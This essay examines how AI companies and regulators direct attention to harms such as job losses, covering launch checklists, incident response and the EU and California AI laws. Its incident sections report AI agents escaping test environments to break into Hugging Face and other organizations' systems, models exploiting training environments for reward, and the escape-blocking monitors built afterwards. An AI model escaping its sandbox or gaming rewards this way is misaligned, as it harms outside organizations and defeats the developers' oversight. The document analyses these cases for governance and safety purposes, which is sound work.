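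The share needs to be defined as carefully as the level that triggers a review. Suppose a client receives 10,000 refund complaints a month and the agent closes 3,100 of them without human help. The agent's share is 31%, and the review begins. If the sales team instead counts all 20,000 of the client's customer contacts, the share is 15.5%. The team could also have a person click "approve" on every refund, which would reduce the share to zero while saving nearly as much labor. A safer definition would credit the agent with any complaint that takes less than a minute of human time.

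A trigger for each client misses harm spread across many clients. If each of the 32 clients that stay below 30% leaves eight posts unfilled, together they account for 256 of the 400 unfilled posts. The company therefore needs a second trigger for the total, such as a review after every 100 unfilled posts, which would happen about every three months. If a client won't give its figures, the company should assume eight unfilled posts a year. Otherwise, account managers will have a reason not to ask for them.

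None of this makes job losses costly to the company. When a client reaches 30%, the sales team will probably see it as a success. A chief executive who agrees can keep signing waivers, though the auditor would at least be able to count them.

### What checklists change

When a trigger applies, the team usually fills out a form. The form may be a checklist of questions or steps to confirm before proceeding, or an impact assessment, which is a longer written analysis of whom the product may affect. If the team can't release the product until somebody approves the form, the form is part of a launch gate.

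Researchers have better evidence of what practitioners want from these forms than of what the forms achieve. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist. They concluded that it could turn informal habits into a regular process and strengthen employees who were already arguing for fairness. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and other colleagues studied how 13 practitioners adapted the checklist to their own products. Adapting it created extra work, and it was not always clear who should do that work. Both studies concern fairness, and neither measured whether a checklist changed what a company released.

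The wider research has the same gap. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, but these often don't suit the particular product or how its team works. They advise regulators to look for real accountability, not just completed procedures. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned an impact assessment to some AI launches and compared the decisions. The reminders in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment come fairly close, but programmers can ignore a reminder without answering it, which a launch gate doesn't allow.

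A company can collect its own evidence on whether the form changes launch decisions. A team can save its launch plan before filling in the form, and somebody outside the team can later compare that plan with the one the company approved. Suppose the form takes six hours and changes three of 20 launches. That is 120 hours of work, or 40 hours for each changed decision, which seems worthwhile if one of the changes gave 300 people warning that their jobs might go. If nothing changed in 20 launches, the form probably isn't affecting decisions. The count can miss some changes, though, because a team that knows the questions may fix its plan before saving it.

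### The risks that aren't on the list

Lists may also narrow attention to what is on them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes this objection to the rule that a lab must be able to describe how a capability would cause harm before tracking it. The post calls it "doomed" to defend only against moves that one can describe in detail, particularly with AI that acts on its own. A completed list can also give people an excuse to stop looking for other risks. The team may answer every question about fairness and privacy and get its approval without considering the call centre.

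OpenAI's reply is also about attention. It set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and a list of 50 risks would defeat that purpose. This is a good reason to keep bioweapons and unfilled posts on separate lists, with different people responsible for each, but it doesn't justify having no list for unfilled posts.

A team without a list wouldn't necessarily look more widely either, since its attention would probably go to whatever was in the bug tracker. A second tier may help because it gives people somewhere to put risks they can't yet measure, though somebody still has to decide what goes in it. OpenAI's research categories serve this purpose, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels in some areas to supplement its critical ones.

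A published list also lets outsiders see when a risk is removed, which is why critics could protest when OpenAI dropped persuasion. Companies can still change their lists with little publicity. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update was the first that the company published without a press release.

The refund company could add an open question to its form asking who might be harmed in a way that the other questions miss. People will often leave it empty or write "none", so someone from outside the team, such as a former call-centre worker, should fill it in first. Once a year the company could read all the answers together and add a specific question about any harm that several teams had named. To keep the form short, the company would then have to drop another question, and it should record who chose which one to drop and why.

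## Using incidents before attention fades

A harm found in the refund company's yearly reading of its forms may still wait a long time before anyone works on it, while an accident can get people working within hours. In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own tests for something similar two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. But many accidents change nothing, and even when one does, companies often drift back to their old priorities.

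### Which events an industry notices

In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) compared eight environmental events that might have concerned the American chemical industry. They paired similar events, such as two oil spills of almost the same size, and measured the industry's attention by counting articles in the trade magazine *Chemical Week*.

| Event | *Chemical Week*, first month | *Chemical Week*, first year | *New York Times*, first year |
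|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, a book on pesticides (1962) | 2 | 10 | 21 |
| Cuyahoga River fire (1969) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First Earth Day (1970) | 2 | 3 | 31 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, a book on economic collapse (1972) | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Love Canal, homes built on chemical waste (1978) | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill (1979) | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill (1989) | 0 | 2 | 124 |
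| Earth Day anniversary (1990) | 6 | 6 | 33 |

The amount of outside news doesn't explain these differences. *Chemical Week* ignored the *Burmah Agate* spill, even though the *New York Times* gave it more coverage than it gave *Silent Spring*. Hoffman and Ocasio think blame matters more. When oily waste on the Cuyahoga River caught fire, Cleveland's newspaper treated it as an embarrassment to the city and named no company. At Love Canal, reporters named the Hooker Chemical Company from the start and soon asked where other firms had put their waste. An industry may also notice an event it isn't blamed for if its members worry about their image. *Chemical Week* covered the *Exxon Valdez* mainly because of the question of whether the industry's products could clean up the oil.

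Only *Silent Spring* and Love Canal stayed in *Chemical Week*'s coverage for most of a year, and both led to disputes. Monsanto published a parody of *Silent Spring*, and the magazine argued that Hooker had no legal liability for Love Canal. Hoffman and Ocasio infer that an event remains an issue when insiders and outsiders dispute who is accountable and the dispute challenges how the industry sees itself. If they are right, a company that apologizes and repairs the fault within days may stop thinking about the wider problem sooner.

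Eight events are enough to suggest a theory but not to test it, and magazine articles aren't engineering work. Hoffman and Ocasio cite the newspapers' earlier reports as evidence that blame came before the industry's attention. But a weekly magazine will usually report events later than a daily newspaper anyway.

### How companies drift back

*Attentional Triangulation* (Rerup, 2009) uses qualitative data collected over time to study a crisis that surprised Novo Nordisk, a maker of diabetes drugs. People at different levels of the company attended to different issues, and nobody put the weak signs of danger together. Rerup concluded that a company is more likely to spot such dangers if its attention is stable, rich in detail and consistent across the organization. The study helps explain how attention fails, but we can't infer from one company's crisis how long attention usually lasts afterwards.

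Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) studied this drift in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, their data cover 146 pharmaceutical firms from 1997 to 2004. After a serious error with a drug, firms ran more extensive clinical trials, published more of the results, and focused less on efficiency and innovation. Over time, their focus shifted back.

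Polidoro gives three reasons for the return. The press and the public move on, a period without failures makes the company feel safe, and new products or cost cuts start to look more urgent. Drug development is slow, so the length of its cycle is a poor guide to how many weeks someone at an AI lab has before attention fades. But all three reasons apply at least as well to a lab, since it may launch several models in the time a drug company needs for one trial.

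### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when agents escaped the test environment. They entered parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, looking for material that would help them pass the test. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report starts well before the intrusion.

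| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't see the importance of the messages in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
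| July 5 | A shared software service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an automated attack | It had already contained the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network | It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

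Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

Before the attack, OpenAI responded most firmly to the failed service. The attention-based view would predict this, because a failed service interrupts other people's work and has alerts and responders, while the agents' messages to each other interrupted nothing. The repair fixed the service but didn't address the agents' persistence in getting around obstacles, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

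The label may have mattered too, as it did at General Motors. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, ones their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models had earned rewards in training for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Better network security would help contain such a model, but it wouldn't stop training from rewarding the behavior.

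### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity test runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had reached the real systems of three organizations because a testing partner's environment had an internet connection that neither company knew about. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

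The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for up to three months, and staff found it in about two days once they had a reason to look. Nobody was blaming Anthropic for the attack on Hugging Face. The company may have searched because it worried about its image, or because it took a rival's failure as a sign that it was more likely to have failed too.

In April, Anthropic had already started a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This shows that a lab can reassign many people without waiting for an accident. But the effort focused mostly on protecting Anthropic's own systems, and the company admits that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Harm to other organizations got much less scrutiny until a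 rival caused such harm.

### What changed, and for how long

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume, giving priority to safety research. OpenAI wrote in July that it accepted that the new controls would slow research, and that it regularly briefed a board committee on them. In the technical report, OpenAI also promises rules on which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Those rules address the June decision to let the test continue.

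Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. External testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking, before every test, that the environment is closed. Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to disclose a pause in training (Nolan, 2026). A pause is probably easier to approve when the main competitor has just announced one.

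It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, the model it rated Critical, and told reporters that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's pauses are easier to attribute to the incidents, because it stopped its own cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

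The effect on OpenAI's teams is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that senior people inside existing teams are responsible for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. That puts the assessors closer to the engineers, but it may make it harder to connect weak signs from different teams, which was Novo Nordisk's problem.

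Attention at OpenAI has lasted at least four months. In August the company required its new monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. By November 18 it was monitoring all internal uses of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Outsiders are helping to sustain that attention. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, other states have asked it to preserve documents, and the European Commission has made inquiries. Four months is still short, and a better test will come when OpenAI is preparing a launch and wants the computing power that monitoring uses.

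### When a harm produces no incident

Job losses are rarely a single event that anyone can investigate. The refund agent's clients leave 400 posts unfilled each year, one at a time, as people quit. The closest case in Hoffman and Ocasio's study is *The Limits to Growth*, which got little attention from *Chemical Week* because it criticized industrial society in general rather than the chemical industry in particular.

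If a reporter named the refund agent in a story about the forty lapsed contracts, the company would probably discuss employment that week. But it might conclude that clients should cut jobs less conspicuously. Leaving posts empty removes just as many jobs as a layoff but attracts less notice, so a company that responds only to incidents may favor it.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from many companies, can partly take the place of an accident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database, already mentions the halt in training and the new security measures, so it can't have prompted them. A database could still help an engineer at another company persuade colleagues by showing that a failure has happened before, much as some responsible-AI staff keep lists of competitors' public failures. But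 this doesn't prove that databases change engineering work. Databases also suit events better than trends, because an entry needs a specific incident, and another post left empty hardly counts as one.

Some evidence suggests that near-miss reports, which describe events that could have done serious harm but didn't, affect engineering. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, when such problems were arising faster than staff could fix them, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Anthropic reported this itself, and also acknowledged that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's June alert shows the same weakness. Someone needs the authority and the time to stop work because of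 a near miss.

User complaints have also led engineers to act, most clearly in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But call-centre workers aren't users of the refund agent, and the people who might have filled the 400 posts may never learn that the agent exists. The company could give clients' staff and their unions a way to complain, but it would hear only from people who knew the agent had affected them.

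A published indicator may suit job losses best, because it can record a slow change and identify a specific company. If the refund company published its clients' unfilled posts every quarter, reporters would have a date, a number and someone to question. It is unclear whether engineers would then do anything different. Labs' economists already publish figures on AI and employment, but no product change has yet been traced to them. Finding out would probably take more research that follows companies over time, which Deng and colleagues call for.

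The clearest successes, at Anthropic and with GPT-4o, all involved faults in the companies' own models, so they are weak evidence that a report, complaint or figure would get engineers to work on a harm that doesn't hurt the company.

### The weeks after an incident

An ordinary product failure can draw attention to a neglected harm. Suppose the refund agent wrongly closes 900 complaints at one client over a weekend, and nobody notices until Monday. By noon the engineers have found and reversed a faulty update, and they could close the ticket at that point.

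During the first week, someone should ask why nobody noticed for two days. It turns out that six people used to handle complaints at weekends, and the client has left their posts empty since it installed the agent. Job losses are now part of an incident that everybody in the company is discussing. The labor economist should say the empty posts caused the delay only if that is true. If the six people could not have seen the closed complaints anyway, somebody will point that out and may trust the economist less next time.

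The company should also check its other 49 clients for the same fault, as Anthropic did when it searched its old tests, and ask whether anyone saw an earlier sign of it. People from support, security and the economist's group should each write down what kind of problem they think it is before they meet. Otherwise the first label it gets, probably "bad update", will determine who works on it.

In the second week, the chief executive should name one owner who can switch off the agent at a client without asking the product manager, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. The on-call engineer should know both names. Otherwise, an engineer who receives an alert on a Saturday may only be able to recommend waiting until Monday.

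The standing rule should be ready by the fourth week, while managers still remember the 900 customers. It might bar the agent from closing complaints whenever the client has nobody on duty to reopen them. Engineers can build this into the permission system so nobody has to remember it. If 15 of the 50 clients have no weekend staff, those clients must hire people or let complaints wait until Monday. Some will object, so the company should decide at once who pays for the extra staff. At the same time, it should fund the monitoring for a year instead of a quarter. Of the 400 posts, the rule protects only those that make the agent safer.

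Before the incident team breaks up, it should set a date about six months later for the auditor to check the rule. Because reading the policy isn't enough, the auditor could arrange for a client to submit a harmless test complaint on a Sunday, have the agent close it wrongly, and time how long a person takes to reopen it. The auditor should also count the exceptions managers have granted and confirm that the rule's owner still has the job. Six months without an incident can create the false sense of security Polidoro describes, and someone may argue that the rule is no longer needed. Dropping it should therefore require the same signature as adopting it, and the signer should see the result of the Sunday test first.

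## Writing regulation that directs a lab's attention

The refund company's chief executive could read the result of the Sunday test and drop the rule anyway, but a company can't drop a law. A law can also make a harm costly to a company that would otherwise lose nothing by it. Eleven of the 35 IBM developers gave regulation as a reason for ranking a risk high. So far, the main laws on advanced AI direct labs' attention mostly to the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Whether laws should also direct attention to job losses depends partly on who can best deal with those losses.

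### Who should deal with societal harms

Governments have a strong claim to be the ones who deal with job losses from automation. Voters can remove a government that handles unemployment badly, and only a government can pay income support or change taxes. An AI lab has no special knowledge of labor policy, and it profits from the automation it would have to judge. If one company held back its agent to protect call-centre jobs, its clients could buy a competitor's.

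For similar reasons, some legal scholars would have the company that deploys an AI system assess the harms of that particular use instead of systemic risks in general. The company would work backwards from each harm to its causes. Outsiders with relevant expertise would take part, because companies are not independent and don't represent everyone their products affect.

For the refund agent, the deployer is the client. It employs the call-center workers, knows who is leaving and already has duties under labor law. Since March 2025, for example, New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed. But a client that leaves eight posts unfilled doesn't have to file a notice, and its assessment could reasonably describe the effect as small. Fifty clients could each reach that conclusion while 400 posts disappeared. Only the company that makes the agent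 has the logs from all 50. The lab that supplies the underlying model may have similar evidence about thousands of products, probably well before official statistics show any change.

Builders don't have all the information either, because their logs record which tasks an agent has taken over but not whether anyone lost a job. What a company knows is a reason to make it share that information, not to let it decide how much unemployment is acceptable. It would be reasonable for builders to report what their agents do, clients to assess the effect on their own staff, and governments to decide who pays. Builders would still have to make some decisions, such as whether the agent hands difficult cases to a person, because nobody else can change the design.

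### Which harms the laws name

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce this requirement on August 2, 2026. Labs can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risks.

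The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the lab must define measurable risk levels, test the model, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The requirements for other societal harms are weaker. When a lab compiles a longer list of possible risks, it must draw on examples that include economic security, democratic processes, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. It then decides which risks on the list are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread widely.

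A lab could argue in good faith that job losses don't meet the first condition, since a refund agent may work just as well on a cheap older model. But the lab must describe to the AI Office how it considered these wider types of risk, so an official can at least ask why job losses are missing. Job losses are outside the four compulsory risks, so if capability levels didn't fit, a lab that listed them could use another criterion, such as the share of clients' work that agents complete alone.

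Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected when a draft of the code made assessing such harms optional. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology chief, quotes official language on harm to democratic processes and economic security. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which apply later, cover systems that hire, assess or dismiss workers, but not systems that do the workers' jobs.

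California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first such law in the United States. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.

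Job losses don't fit any part of this definition. In the earlier example, the wages for the 400 unfilled posts came to $16 million a year, so 63 similar agents would cost workers just over $1 billion a year. That loss would involve no single incident, damaged property or crime. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York's and Illinois's laws on advanced AI also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

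### The attention each instrument creates

Regulators have several instruments, which bring a risk to the attention of different people at different times. The table compares how the EU code, the EU Act and the California law use them.

| Instrument | European Union | California | Effect on job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Four compulsory, others to consider | Catastrophic risks only | An EU lab has to consider economic security but can then leave it out |
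| Disclosure | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Published framework, and a report with each new model | Little, unless the lab lists them |
| Required roles | Named people at every level, with resources | The framework must describe internal governance | Little, unless the lab lists them |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | None, because there is no incident |
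| Whistleblowing | No retaliation for reporting systemic risks to authorities | Protection and an anonymous channel for some staff | None in California |
| Inspection | The AI Office can demand information, test models and impose fines | None in SB 53, though the attorney general can sue | Depends on what inspectors ask about |

A compulsory list probably does the most to put engineers to work, because someone has to build a test for each item. Disclosure is more likely to occupy lawyers and communications staff, mainly around publication dates, and it works better if outsiders read the results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control.

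This complaint has some merit because California can penalize a large lab for breaking its own safety framework. That makes voluntary promises legally binding, which gives labs a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a lab with revenue of $10 billion. Under the EU AI Act, the same lab could be fined up to 3%, or $300 million.

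The code's rules on roles address a problem with making the refund company's head of client accounts the risk owner. A lab can comply by having an executive who runs research or products manage a risk and another executive, who isn't responsible for either, monitor it. The lab's leaders must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The refund company's economist would benefit from a rule like this, but labs have to apply it only to risks they have classed as systemic.

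Incident reporting creates urgency because somebody must decide within days whether an event counts, so the definition of an incident matters a great deal. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

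The EU code requires a lab to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

California's whistleblower rules require a large lab to let certain employees report dangers anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

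These rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. Other engineers still have the state's general protection for reporting broken laws, but leaving 400 posts unfilled isn't illegal. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter thought whistleblower protection had gaps and wanted the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, which it did in November 2025.

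### The first European inquiry

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after their agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered those documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests concern security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

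By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act exempts research, including tests of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. This matters because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging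 Face.

The research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but neither lab meant to test its models on real organizations. The dispute may depend on whether a closed test stays exempt once the model gets out, which a court might have to decide. Both labs also signed the code, agreeing to assess systemic risks throughout development, though breaking a voluntary code isn't an offense in itself. If the exemption does cover such tests, the Act will push labs to concentrate on launches, even though these incidents happened in testing.

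None of the three topics in the AI Office's requests concerns employment. Regulators have limited attention too, and one with a backlog of cyberattacks has much the same reason to postpone work on unemployment as an agent team with a backlog of refund errors. In a 2025 statement that Future of Life Institute reproduces with the code, the chairs warned that AI Office staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people.

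### What privacy law changed inside companies

The AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether any of these instruments changes what engineers do, but privacy law has a longer record. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers attributed much of their growing influence to two developments. State laws had begun to require companies to notify people of data breaches, which made failures public and expensive. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also bringing cases under broad standards of unfair and deceptive conduct. Companies couldn't meet those standards by completing a checklist, so they needed someone senior to anticipate what regulators and the public would object to next.

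Nine leading privacy officers can explain how they gained influence, but not how typical they were or whether engineers noticed that influence. Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Many thought of privacy narrowly, as notifying users or keeping data secure, and privacy specialists often had little part in design. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that companies had produced policies, assessments and training that looked like compliance but did little for users.

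These findings can both be true, because a privacy officer can get the chief executive's attention while engineers go on designing products as before. Waldman's interviewees weren't a representative sample either, so we can't easily tell how often this happens. There is some evidence, though, that breach-notification laws helped the public. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states that adopted these laws at different times, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

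Breach laws may also have influenced which privacy problems companies work on. The IBM developers gave high priority to data leaks but much less attention to the gradual collection of personal data. A leak starts a legal deadline for reporting it. European law also restricts collection, but excessive collection rarely produces a single event that somebody has to report. Clients would be angry about leaks even without these laws, so the interviews can't show how much of the difference is due to the laws.

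Meta's privacy reviews show how a required procedure can change over the years. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled with the FTC and agreed to run a privacy program that outsiders would assess every two years. The assessor, PwC, found the company's controls effective for 2015 to 2017, the period when the press first reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users.

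In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating the earlier settlement and set stricter terms. Facebook had to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before launch and document its decisions. It also needed a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy, an outside assessor, and quarterly certifications from its chief executive. Most advocates for work on a neglected risk could not expect to get a launch gate, specific roles, and outside checks all together.

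In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously had to approve changes. Under the plan, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision. Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and harmful content. The company said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated issues. That October, news organizations reported that Meta was cutting jobs in the group that handled risk reviews.

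If most product changes are trivial, automating decisions on those can leave reviewers more time for the rest. But if the product team's answers to a questionnaire determine which changes count as trivial, a harm the team overlooks won't appear in its answers, and nobody outside the team may ever consider it. Meta could keep reviewing every product, as the order required, while fewer people thought about each one. A regulator who wants a person outside the team to consider a launch should probably write that into the rule.

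### Telling real compliance from paper compliance

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained decoupling, in which organizations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them to, then keep those structures apart from daily work to avoid disrupting it. This can happen without anyone lying, as when the staff of an ethics office are sincere and busy but product teams carry on without them.

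In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this from a case in which a company carries out its policy faithfully but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. In the first case, the refund company might adopt a rule that clients must warn their staff and then never ask whether they did. In the second, it might collect a signed confirmation from every client, although the warnings were buried in a newsletter that few call-centre workers read. An inspector who only checks procedures would notice that the company never asked its clients, but not that few workers had seen the warnings.

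The most direct test of a company's reviews is whether they delay or alter launches. An inspector with legal powers can choose which launches to examine and compare companies, which the company's own auditor can't do. The inspector needs a large enough sample. If a working review would change one launch in 20, a random sample of 20 launches would still have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no changed launch. With 60 launches, the chance is about 5%, so finding no changes would be good reason to suspect that the reviews aren't working.

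Even then, teams may be fixing problems before the review, so the inspector should look at a few early designs too. The inspector should also consider what changed, and give less weight to an extra sentence in the terms of service than to a removed feature.

Staff time is another test, as long as the inspector separates work on the product from work on the paperwork. If a lab spent 300 hours writing about economic effects and five hours changing anything because of them, the report was probably the main result. For systemic risks, the inspector could also ask about computing power, which the EU code lists among the resources that responsible staff need. Anthropic was able to withdraw METR's check of this, but a company would find it harder to refuse a regulator.

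Warnings also leave records, particularly where the law requires a company to answer them. An inspector could choose 20 warnings and find out how long each answer took, whether the person who answered could have stopped the work, and what happened next. A prompt reply by itself is weak evidence that a warning was handled well. OpenAI's staff answered the network alert in June 2026 quickly, but they let the test continue. If a lab with thousands of employees has received no warnings, its staff may not trust the channel for raising them.

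California's law creates some of these records but doesn't give officials the power to inspect them. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

Labs will also learn which figures inspectors collect. A lab could delay a few unimportant launches by a day to improve its record. Inspectors can make this harder by changing what they sample each year and by talking to engineers without their managers present.

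### What a rule pushes aside

A law can direct attention before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use this effect, because companies that expect regulation may start building the staff and expertise they need to comply. But a company may move those people from other work.

Suppose a lab has 34 people assessing the EU's four compulsory risks and six studying economic and social effects (these figures are invented). A stricter rule on the compulsory risks means they now need 38 people. Unless the lab hires four more, four of the six have to move, and its work on economic and social effects falls by two-thirds. How much other work a rule displaces therefore depends on whether the lab treats its risk budget as fixed, and there is little evidence on how labs behave.

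Reporting duties can also affect how people label incidents. Someone who knows that calling an event a "breach" starts a five-day deadline may call it an "anomaly" instead. To reduce this temptation, the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Defining incidents by what happened, such as a model reaching a computer outside the test, would also help because the label would matter less.

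A rule on job losses could require fairly little of builders. Once a year, a company whose agents do a large amount of work for clients might report how much of that work the agents complete without a person, broken down by industry. The refund company already has this figure in its logs, so reporting it might take five days. Clients would report how many posts they had left unfilled, and economists at the labor ministry would add up the results. If they found a sharp fall in call-centre jobs, the ministry could ask the company to say in writing whether a different design would help.

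The rule should also have a review date. The EU code's chairs suggested updating the code regularly, such as every two years.

The annual report would give governments better information, but the refund company would still bear only about 0.1% of the cost of the lost jobs. A charge on automated work could raise that share, but it would also make useful automation more expensive, even where no jobs are lost. A legislature would have to decide whether the protection justified the added expense.
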